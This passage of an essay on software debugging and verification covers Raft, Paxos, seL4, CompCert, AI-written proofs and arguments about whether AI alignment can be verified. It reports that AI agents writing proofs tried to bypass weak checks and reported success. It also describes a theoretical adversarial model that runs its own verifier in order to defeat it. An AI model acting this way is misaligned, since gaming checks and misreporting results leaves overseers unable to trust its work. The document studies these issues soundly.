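The people who designed Raft also designed the test, so it may have favoured Raft. They took sensible precautions against bias by having the same lecturer teach both algorithms, pairing quiz questions of similar difficulty, grading with a rubric, and making all the materials public. Paxos even had two advantages, since 15 students already had some experience of it and its lecture was 14% longer. Still, a lecturer may explain a favourite design better without meaning to, and Ongaro and Ousterhout concede that students who knew the hypothesis may have leaned towards Raft in the survey. Their statistical model also predicted Raft scores 6.3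 points lower for students who had taken the Paxos quiz first, an effect they could not explain.

For debugging, the low scores may matter more than the gap between them. Raft was designed to be understood, yet after a lecture on it the average student earned only 43% of the marks. The experiment also didn't test whether students could build either algorithm or find a fault in one.

In *Paxos vs Raft*, Howard and Mortier (2020) question whether the algorithm itself makes Raft easier to understand. They rewrote a simplified Paxos in Raft's vocabulary and layout, and found that the two then differed only in how they choose a leader. They thought Raft's method was slightly, but not significantly, easier to understand. Paxos is simpler in one respect, because a new leader relabels old entries with its own term, which avoids the trap with servers 1 and 5. Howard and Mortier suspect that much of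 Raft's advantage comes from the clear writing in the 2014 paper.

Howard and Mortier didn't test their version of Paxos on readers, and it settles log entries in order, as Raft does. They note that Paxos doesn't require this ordering, and that the ordering avoids the complications of filling gaps. Some of the clarity they attribute to presentation may therefore come from this design decision. But if they are even partly right about presentation, a better explanation can give designers more understanding to spare without making the system slower.

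### From one page to a working system

Google's engineers had already found a large gap between the published Paxos algorithm and a working implementation when they used it to rebuild the database under Chubby, a service that other Google systems rely on for coordination. Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone (2007) report in *Paxos Made Live* that what fit on a page of pseudocode took several thousand lines of C++ to implement.

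Much of the extra code handled problems that the proofs left out. Paxos assumes that a server keeps a record of its promises, but a corrupted disk may destroy that record. The engineers made a server with a corrupted disk rebuild its data and stay out of the voting until it had observed one complete new round. They also needed a way to add and remove servers, but found neither a full description nor a proof of one in the literature. They wrote that a system built this way ends up resting on "an unproven protocol".

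The team made its code easier to understand and debug. It wrote the core algorithm in a small special-purpose language, which kept it separate from the rest of the code and short enough to fit on one screen. Late in the project, the team had to change the rules for joining and leaving the group, which took about an hour, plus three days to update the tests. The tests simulated crashes and network failures from a random seed, so an engineer could replay any failure exactly. Some bugs appeared only after weeks of simulated execution.

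Fault tolerance can also hide faults. The engineers once started a group of five servers with one server's name misspelled. The group seemed to work because the other four formed a majority, but it could survive only one failure instead of two.

### A simple rule that was wrong

Changing the set of servers caused trouble for Raft as well. The 2014 paper uses a transitional stage, during which every decision needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. In his doctoral dissertation, Ongaro offered a simpler method of adding or removing one server at a time. Majorities of two groups that differ by one server always overlap, so the transitional stage seemed unnecessary.

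In 2015 Ongaro announced that this method was unsafe. Huanchen Zhang, who was formalizing it with Brandon Amos for a class project at Carnegie Mellon, had found a counterexample by hand. The shortest version starts with four servers.

1. Server 1 is the leader. It writes an entry removing server 4, which leaves the group {1, 2, 3}, but loses contact before anyone else receives it.
2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2. It writes an entry removing server 3, which leaves {1, 2, 4}, and copies it to server 4. Two of the three members now hold the entry, so it is final.
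3. Server 1 returns, still using the group {1, 2, 3}. It wins an election with its own vote and that of server 3, and overwrites the final entry.

Servers 2 and 4 formed the majority that made the decision, and servers 1 and 3 formed the majority that overturned it. Each new group differs from the original by one server, but the new groups differ from each other by two. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) traces all known variants of the bug to this cause.

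Ongaro's repair requires a new leader to finalize an entry from its own term before it changes the group. He reached it after several wrong or ugly attempts, and at the time he had no formal safety proof for either method of changing the group. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2021) later gave a machine-checked proof for a related method used in the MongoDB database.

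This episode is mixed evidence about margin. The designer aimed for simplicity but still made a serious mistake, and it was in the simpler of his two methods. But a student could find the fault without a computer, and the repair fits in one sentence.

The core of Raft has held up better. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Woos, Wilcox and colleagues, 2016), part of the University of Washington's Verdi project, gives a machine-checked proof that its implementation of Raft never lets servers carry out different commands at the same position. The proof does not show that the system will eventually answer every request. The 2014 paper lists five properties that Raft maintains, but the proof needed 90 invariants and about 45,000 new lines. So even an algorithm designed to be easy to understand depends on far more than a person is likely to keep in mind.

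For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in Verdi's Raft and two other verified systems. They found 16, none of them in the protocols. Eight were in the unverified code that connects Verdi's Raft to the network and the disk.

Most programmers who implement Raft have no such proof. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (Lim, 2026) reports that Antithesis, which sells a testing system, found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested. One was in HashiCorp's widely used version, where most messages go through a single queue. Heartbeats, the regular messages that show a leader is still running, skip the queue, presumably for speed. A heartbeat from a new leader can therefore raise a server's term number just as that server, still acting as the old leader, is writing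 an entry. The entry gets the new term's number, although this server never led that term. Two different entries can then have the same position and term, which Raft's theory rules out, and the logs diverge.

Red Hat Research's *Correctness in distributed systems* (2024) describes a similar fault in another implementation, jgroups-raft. The developers added a check that each term has at most one leader, and the check failed. They fixed the fault by making each update to the algorithm's state happen in a single step.

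Nobody has run the same tests on a matching set of Paxos systems, so the bugs don't show that Raft's simplicity achieved nothing. They do suggest that an easy explanation can make people overconfident. *Students' Guide to Raft* warns that readers who treat the Raft paper's one-page summary as an informal guide quickly get a mostly working system and then run into problems.

### What simplicity costs

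The computer scientist Tony Hoare made the classic case for simple designs in his 1980 Turing Award lecture. He said there are two ways to construct a software design. One is to make it so simple that there are "obviously no deficiencies", and the other is to make it so complicated that there are "no obvious deficiencies". He considered the first far more difficult.

Raft's abandoned ranking scheme was becoming Hoare's second kind of design, one too complicated for its flaws to be obvious. Each version looked fine until somebody thought of another case. But the single-server rule shows that a design can seem to pass Hoare's test for simplicity and still be wrong. It came with a short, convincing argument and seemed obviously right until someone wrote it out precisely and found a bug. A simple design still needs that kind of checking, though the checking is easier.

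Simplicity can also reduce performance. Raft settles entries in order, so one delayed entry holds up those behind it, whereas Paxos can settle later ones in the meantime. Raft's elections can also end in a split vote, which the version of Paxos that Howard and Mortier describe avoids by giving each server its own set of term numbers. But Howard and Mortier found Raft's elections surprisingly efficient, because candidates with outdated logs cannot win and so the servers never have to send entries to a new leader. With their shortcut for heartbeats, HashiCorp's programmers gave up some of Raft's simplicity to regain some speed.

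### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who need the performance of a complex system can sometimes keep a simple one ready to take over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, the **Simplex architecture**, at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor decides when to switch to a simple controller that engineers have verified.

A warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 4 metres per second. Its complex controller plans fast, efficient routes, and nobody fully understands it. Its simple controller only brakes, slowing the robot by 2 metres per second every second. Braking to a stop takes 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, so it must also allow for the worst the complex controller could do before the next check. If the robot can speed up as quickly as it can brake, it could travel another 0.41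 metres in that time and reach 4.2 metres per second. It would then need 4.41 metres to stop, so the monitor switches to braking whenever the wall is less than 4.82 metres away.

The invariant is that the robot always has enough room to stop. Its proof covers the brakes, the monitor and the laws of motion, but not the route planner. The engineers need enough spare understanding to debug the simple parts, while the planner can have faults they never find. But the proof depends on its assumptions about the world. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 8 metres to stop, and the monitor will switch too late.

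An aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so its backup controller must be able to fly it. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example in a 2001 article. The 777's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller was based on the simpler control laws of the older 747. For this to work, the normal controller must keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

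The fallback can be used only if some simple action is safe from any state the system may be in, and if the monitor can detect danger while that action still works. The complex controller must also be unable to disable the monitor or the simple controller. Consensus meets these conditions only in part. A Raft leader that cannot reach a majority can safely stop making decisions. But when a bug makes the logs diverge, each server's log may look normal, and clients may already have acted on the servers' answers. Google's engineers had Chubby's servers periodically compare checksums of their databases. The comparisons exposed three inconsistencies, one of which the engineers never explained, and people had to repair the damage by hand each time.

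## seL4 and CompCert: what full verification costs and leaves out

The proof of Verdi's Raft covers the algorithm but not the code around it. Two other projects attempted proofs about complete working programs. **seL4** is an operating-system kernel, the part that has unlimited access to the hardware and can undermine everything else if it goes wrong. **CompCert** is a compiler, which translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Each has a machine-checked proof that it matches a formal specification. One of the teams kept careful records of how much work its proof took, and other people have since searched for bugs that the proofs missed.

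### One kernel, described three times

A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, announced seL4's proof in 2009. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does, but not how. The executable specification adds how each operation works, using explicit lists and queues. The team generated it from a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language that translates easily into logic. The third level is the C code that runs on the machine. Programmers wrote this code by hand to make it fast.

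For example, the scheduler decides which thread (a program or part of one) runs next. At the abstract level, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. At the executable level, it keeps a queue for each priority, starts at the highest and takes the first ready thread it finds. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

A **refinement proof** connects two levels by showing that whatever the detailed version does, the abstract version allows. The team first defined which detailed states correspond to which abstract ones. Then, for every kind of step, they proved this:

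> If detailed state *s* corresponds to abstract state *σ*, and the detailed version can step from *s* to *s′*, then the abstract version can step from *σ* to some *σ′* that corresponds to *s′*.

If the two versions start in corresponding states, they stay in corresponding states, for the same reason that a loop's invariant stays true.

Suppose threads A, B and C are ready, and thread D is waiting for a message but is still at the head of the top queue, just in front of B. The detailed scheduler checks D, removes it because it isn't ready, and moves on to B. The abstract scheduler could also have picked B, so the step matches. If the programmers had forgotten to check whether D was ready, the kernel would have switched to D. No abstract step does that, so the proof would have failed at this point.

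The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. This is true whatever the programs running on the kernel do, even if they are malicious. Because of this refinement, someone who wants to know more about the kernel can often work with the abstract specification, which is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation.

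Refinement guarantees only what the higher-level specification requires. seL4's abstract scheduler may always pick the idle thread, so a scheduler that never ran any program would satisfy this part of the specification. The team deliberately left the scheduling policy open so that implementers could choose their own. Still, the example shows how much depends on validating the specification, which Klein and colleagues concede the proof doesn't cover.

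### The theory behind one pointer test

The seL4 team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort on the first refinement.

One group of invariants justifies a shortcut in the seL4 kernel. Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, tokens that give the holder a right to use some part of the system. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching the whole machine would be slow, so the kernel checks a single pointer, which shows whether the capability for that block has any descendants. One invariant is that every object containing references to other objects has a capability somewhere. Another is that any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. So if there are no descendants, the block contains no objects that hold references to others. A third invariant, that references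 can always be followed back, rules out stray pointers from elsewhere.

A programmer who knows the invariants can tell whether the pointer test in the C code is safe, and which changes elsewhere in the kernel would make it unsafe. Neither is clear from the test alone. These invariants are the theory one level above the code, and the figures for seL4 are unusual in measuring the effort it required.

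### Twenty-three lines of proof for each line of C

| | Writing the kernel | Proving it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 8,700 of C | 200,000 of proof script | 23 to 1 |
| Effort, including new proof tools | 2.2 person-years | about 20 person-years | 9 to 1 |
| Effort, excluding those tools | 2.2 person-years | 11 person-years | 5 to 1 |
| The team's forecast for another kernel | 2 person-years | 6 person-years | 3 to 1 |

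The first ratio is slightly too low. The proof covers only 7,500 lines of the C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group's own site, so the ratio is about 27 to 1. The last row is a forecast by people who wanted others to try the method.

Kernighan said debugging is twice as hard as writing the code. If "hard" means effort, ruling out bugs in seL4 took five to nine times as much effort as writing the kernel. If it means the minimum ability required, the figures are less informative. Isabelle, the proof checker, handled one lemma at a time, so nobody had to keep all 200,000 lines of the proof in mind, but the team still needed people who could invent the invariants.

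Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Together, that is about one defect for every 54 lines. Ordinary use had found a tenth of them, though systematic testing would surely have found more. Slides from NICTA (2009) list roughly 150 more bugs in the design and 150 in the specification, for a total of about 460.

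The bugs in the C code were mostly shallow ones, such as typos, misreadings of the specification, and places that somebody had forgotten to update. For instance, the processor's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel compared the result with NULL. Many such bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first refinement, done before the proof reached the C code, had exposed the deeper faults, such as missing checks on user input. That refinement contained the theoretical work and took 8 of the 11 person-years.

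Changing the kernel takes effort in proportion to how many invariants the change disturbs, so even a small change to the C code can take a long time to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. A new kind of capability that disappears after one use added less than 5% to the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to verify.

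### What the designers gave up

No method can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, so a team that wants a proof has to write a program it can prove correct. seL4's designers changed the kernel in several ways to make the proof possible.

Interrupts are hardware signals that normally break into whatever the processor is doing. If one could arrive at any line of code, the proof would have to cover its effects at every line. seL4 therefore runs with interrupts mostly off and checks for them at a few chosen points, which slows its response somewhat. The 2009 proof covers only one processor, because proofs about several things happening at once are much harder. Device drivers and the code that determines which programs get memory run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers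 and taking the address of a local variable.

These restrictions slowed seL4 surprisingly little. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for hand-written assembly in a comparable kernel, though the fast C code had not yet been verified. When a team at UCLA tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s, the simplifications it made slowed the system by a factor of about ten. Klein and colleagues say that having to prove seL4 correct repeatedly led them to a better design. They were judging their own work, but Raft's designers also arrived at a better design when they replaced their ranking scheme with a random delay.

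Some of the complexity has only moved, though. A driver outside the kernel can still have bugs, and the code that allocates memory still has to be correct. But people can now examine each one separately.

### CompCert and the random programs

The 2009 proof assumed that GCC, the compiler the team used, would translate the C code correctly. But compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, and they can introduce errors when they do. A compiler may correctly simplify "x equals 3 or x is less than 10" to "x is less than 10", since 3 is less than 10. If it also simplifies "x equals 3 or x is less than 2" to "x is less than 2", the program goes wrong when x is 3, even though its source code is correct.

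Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built a tool called Csmith to look for such errors. It generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. Testers compile each program with several compilers and compare the results. Over three years, Yang's team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. According to *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011), every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

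That includes CompCert, but its bugs were of a different kind. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy led the CompCert project. In its refinement proof, the source program serves as the specification, and the compiled program may do only what the source allows. The proof shows that the compiler translates each construct of the language correctly, and extends this result to whole programs. Unlike seL4's proof, which is about a single program, CompCert's covers every program the verified part of the compiler accepts.

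Csmith found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert but none in its verified core, although the corresponding parts of the other compilers had many bugs. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, according to the Csmith paper, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

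This is about as close as the subject comes to a controlled trial of verification, because the same tool tested both proved and unproved compilers. But CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer places to go wrong, and testing that finds no errors can't show that there are none. Still, the tool found errors only in the unproved parts of CompCert, which would be unlikely if the proof had made no difference.

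### What every proof takes for granted

The **trusted base** is everything a proof assumes to be correct, so the proof can't rule out faults in it. Its contents vary little between projects.

| Assumed to be right | seL4 (2009) | CompCert | Verdi's Raft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | what each kernel call does | the meaning of C and of assembly code | what clients may expect |
| Model of the surroundings | the ARM processor | the target processor | which failures can occur |
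| Unproved code | assembly and start-up code | code that reads C and prints assembly | network and disk code |
| Compiler | GCC | OCaml | OCaml |
| Proof checker | Isabelle | Coq | Coq |

The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in Verdi and two other verified systems, IronFleet and Chapar, all came from this list. Some crashed servers, some gave clients wrong answers, and some invalidated the guarantee itself. MIT's lecture notes on these bugs, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. If it omits the rule that a repeated request takes effect only once, a bank's server could pay the same bill twice and still meet the specification.

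Work on seL4 has moved some of these items out of the trusted base. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the kernel's binary code, the instructions the processor runs, correctly implements the C, so a mistranslation by GCC would no longer go undetected. The security firm Zellic starts from the binary so that it, too, need not trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that this lets the method work for programs in any language.

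Anything outside the proofs still needs ordinary debugging. Version 17.0.0 of seL4 fixed security problems in unverified configurations and audited code that the proofs leave out. In the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the maintainers thank Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. The practical benefit of a proof for debugging is that when a verified kernel misbehaves, its maintainers can skip the verified C and look at a short list of other places.

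Even the proof checker, in the last row of the table, has needed repairs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in the checker of Lean, a proof system he created, and refers to two investigations of such flaws in August. Lean now comes with four extra checkers. Claude wrote one of them, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. The official checker checked that proof, so confidence in the new checker still depends partly on the official one. A Rust version guards against faults in Lean's own compiler, since the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

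### When AI models write the proofs

At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, full verification was impractical for nearly all software. AI models have changed this quickly, and researchers have used seL4's own theorems to measure the progress. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the earlier record was 27%, which GPT-4 reached on 340 theorems. Their own model, small enough to run on local hardware, proved 52% of 660. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, also from 2026, describes a system that combines a trained model with conventional proof tools and reaches up to 77.6%. The sets of theorems differ, so the figures are better evidence of a trend than of how the systems rank.

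*RAIN* (2026) reports success rates above 90% on several benchmarks of proofs about software in Rocq, the current name of Coq. RAIN beats general coding agents that run on cheap models and costs less per solved theorem, but OpenAI's general agent Codex did slightly better when it ran on the stronger GPT-5.4. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that specialised machinery is unnecessary, because an ordinary coding agent can write the proof of a whole lemma.

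Those percentages overstate how much of the work on seL4 an AI could have saved. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the model received each theorem with the definitions and earlier lemmas needed to prove it. People had already decided what to prove and in what order, which took most of the original effort. A percentage of theorems can also make a system look more capable than it is, because it includes easy ones. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole verified programs, gives credit only when an agent proves the entire specification.

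Larger projects give a better idea of how much work verification takes. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports bugs that had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the output at 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, which is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. At this scale, proof length no longer measures human effort, because nobody wrote the lines and presumably nobody will read most of them.

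The property was also much weaker than seL4's. Each proof shows that, from one of 239 entry points, a program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or a memory error. It doesn't show that the output is right, and it assumes a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux on one type of processor. Google DeepMind's agents have attempted something more demanding. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes over three million lines of Lean that verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions.

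The clearest estimate of the saving comes from the German security company secunet. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software, including cryptography and several network protocols. The proof tool accepted 49,280 claims, and human supervision cost roughly a twentieth to a fortieth as much as comparable verification by hand. Most of the claims were again that the software had no run-time errors, and only selected parts were proved fully correct.

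Philipp also found defects that the proof tool could not detect. Tests with known answers, trials against other people's software and human review of the specifications exposed them. Where the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes the same trouble in more detail. Its agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, built verified programs to check the answers of automatic logic solvers. One checker passed verification, but the code that printed its verdict could print the wrong one. A test meant to compare files had the wrong file names and compared nothing, though the agent caught and reported that error itself. The agents' own checks had passed on all the faulty work, and only independent review and testing exposed it. For Kernighan's question, this means that reliable checking still depends on someone other than the agent understanding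 the checks well enough to design them.

### Whether the specification is now the main expense

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but a rough calculation supports them. seL4's own proof took 11 person-years, or 132 person-months. If supervising an AI model took 20 to 40 times less effort than writing the proof by hand, it would take between 3.3 and 6.6 person-months. The abstract specification took about four. The two tasks would then require roughly equal effort, and the specification would become the larger one as models improve.

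For weak properties, the specification can take almost no work to write. Anthropic and Theorem took theirs from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and check for crashes. Everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, so nobody had to work out what the library was for. Specifying what a kernel or a bank's server should do is harder, because someone has to work that out first.

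AI models can draft specifications too, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft. It returned essentially the specification from the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, the specifications they wrote scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

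In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would be right to accept it, because the error is in the formal statement it was given.

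The calculation for seL4 also leaves out later changes to the specification. The four months went into a first version, and the first refinement then led to some 300 changes. Some were for convenience, but many corrected mistakes that people noticed because they were struggling to prove something false. Writing the proof helped the team find out what it wanted. If an agent writes the proof instead, nobody gains that understanding unless a person looks at what the agent changed to make the proof succeed. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that the whole saving is real.

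A specification that runs is easier to check. seL4's team ran real software on its Haskell prototype before the proof was finished. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of Python's behaviour. OpenNET reports that the team tested that account by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences in the other 850 or so were known edge cases. Comparing results this way requires a program that already does what people want, and the designer of a new system doesn't have one.

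## What no checker can prove about all programs, or about itself

Nobody can build a tool that decides, for every program and every specification, whether the two match. Such a tool would have saved seL4's designers from reshaping their kernel. The mathematician Alan Turing found in 1936 why it is impossible. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what a reasoning system can prove about its own reliability. Better engineering won't remove either limit, but both rule out less than people sometimes conclude.

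### A program that defeats its checker

Perhaps the simplest question about a program is whether it ever stops. Suppose somebody has written `halts(program, input)`, which always answers this question and is always right. Anyone could then write:

```
contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Programmers routinely do something similar when they use a C compiler to compile the compiler's own source code.

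When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so a perfect `halts` cannot exist. For any real checker, the same construction produces a program on which that checker gives a wrong answer or never answers. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question **undecidable** if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

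In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. **Rice's theorem** is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

The weather program is enough to show why. Take any program `p` and any input `i`, and write:

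```
suspect(readings):
    run p on i and ignore the result
    return highest(readings)
```

If `p` stops on `i`, then `suspect` reports the day's highest reading, just as the repaired weather program does. If `p` never stops, `suspect` never reports anything. A tool that could tell whether an arbitrary program reports the highest reading could therefore tell whether `p` stops on `i`, which Turing ruled out. The argument works equally well for other properties, with another program in place of `highest`. (If a program that never answers happens to have the property, use a replacement that lacks it and reverse the verdict.)

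Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. A tool can easily check whether a program contains a `goto`, so a team can enforce coding rules like seL4's automatically. The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes gives no answer. KeY, the tool that exposed TimSort's fault, may fail to prove a true statement, but people can still rely on the proofs it accepts.

### Hard even when finite

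Strictly speaking, neither theorem applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states. If it runs for more than 2^*n* steps without stopping or receiving new input, it must have been in the same state twice, and it will loop forever. A checker can therefore simulate the machine, count the steps and determine whether it will stop.

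Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that checking one computer would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it. This overstates the memory needed. Checking a machine with *n* bits of memory takes *n* bits to simulate it and about another *n* to count its steps, so roughly twice the memory is enough. The difficulty is time, because the checker may have to simulate as many steps as the machine has states. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

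A cleverer method might avoid stepping through the states, but for many properties computer scientists doubt that one exists. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists several examples, including checking a finite system against rules about the order of events, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a modest amount of memory is enough to solve it, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the word "unverifiability" for both undecidable problems and merely intractable ones, either of which can leave a person without an answer in practice.

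Trained networks raise a simpler form of the same problem. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through layers of nodes in one direction. A common type of node, a ReLU, adds up its inputs multiplied by fixed weights, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of networks with these nodes is NP-complete. One bad input is enough to prove that a property fails, and checking that input is quick. But every known method for finding a bad input, or confirming that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

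The reason is that a few nodes can do logic. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which is "and". Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*) is 1 when at least one of them is, which is "or", and 1 − *x* is "not". A network can therefore encode a logical puzzle with hundreds of yes-or-no unknowns. To find out whether its output can ever reach 1, a verifier has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all such puzzles. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

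Yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of real networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, designed to run on board aircraft. For certain inputs, they proved that small disturbances would not change the network's advice. A ReLU node has two modes, depending on whether its total is positive. Once a verifier fixes every node's mode, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2^300 combinations of modes, far too many to try. The team's algorithm, Reluplex, puts off choosing a node's mode for as long as possible, because the other constraints often make the choice unnecessary. When it does have to guess, it backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. Verification can still take exponential time in the worst case, but it did not for these networks.

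### From halting to alignment

An AI system is **aligned** if it behaves as people intend. Several recent papers use these theorems to assess whether anyone can verify alignment, and they reach very different conclusions from much the same mathematics.

Melo and colleagues adapt Turing's construction. Their adversarial model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model then produces a misaligned output for at least one input if the verdict is "aligned", and only aligned outputs if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

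Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from components and operations with proven guarantees, instead of trying to certify an arbitrary model afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge function inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. This design closely resembles the Simplex architecture, and it also requires that some acceptable action is always available. It moves the hardest part of the problem into the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that somebody has already written a correct judge.

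They also say that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. That is true if its inputs have a fixed size, because a checker can in principle try them all. It isn't true in general, as this program illustrates:

```
add(a, b):
    run p for a steps
    if p has stopped by then:
        return a + b + 1
    return a + b
```

`add` always halts, but it gives the right sum for all numbers only if `p` never stops. Deciding whether `add` is correct is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

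Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible". The most solid of the five mathematical "pillars" behind this claim is a theorem that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into an AI policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables. So some policies are very hard to check, as are some of Katz's networks.

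The geometric argument is weaker. According to Yao, the robustly safe policies have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's weights, so a random choice would never land on one. In a test that is supposed to support this, Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) met the safety threshold. A set of measure zero would have produced none. Yao also argues by counting functions. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions, and the number grows very quickly with more inputs. If only one is safe, safe policies are extremely rare. But the same count applies to addition, and people build machines that add because they don't choose functions at random, and neither does training.

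Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable verifier finishes in a reasonable time. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Tools that calculate rough bounds on a network's output are sound and fast, but they reject some good networks. A benchmark score is quick to compute but can pass a bad system. This is a useful guide to what different tools offer. Agarwal also points out, as some other writers on the subject do not, that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

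But part of Agarwal's proof assumes that a verifier can only run tests. The example is a system with a single internal number, θ, which outputs 1 for any input above θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output for every input outside the range between those numbers, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart. This is a real limit on testing, but a verifier that can read the system's parameters needs only to compare θ with 0.05. The one-line proof for the weather program likewise works from the code without trying any readings.

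Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. It tested a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU nodes, using a method that calculates rough bounds. The method could certify only 49% of the region where the output was supposed to be safe. The shortfall was due to the rough bounds, though Agarwal presents it as the gap that the theory predicts. The 32 nodes divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so an exact method could settle the whole region in moments. The property may also have been false in part of the region, since the trained network had only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points.

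### Two different worst cases

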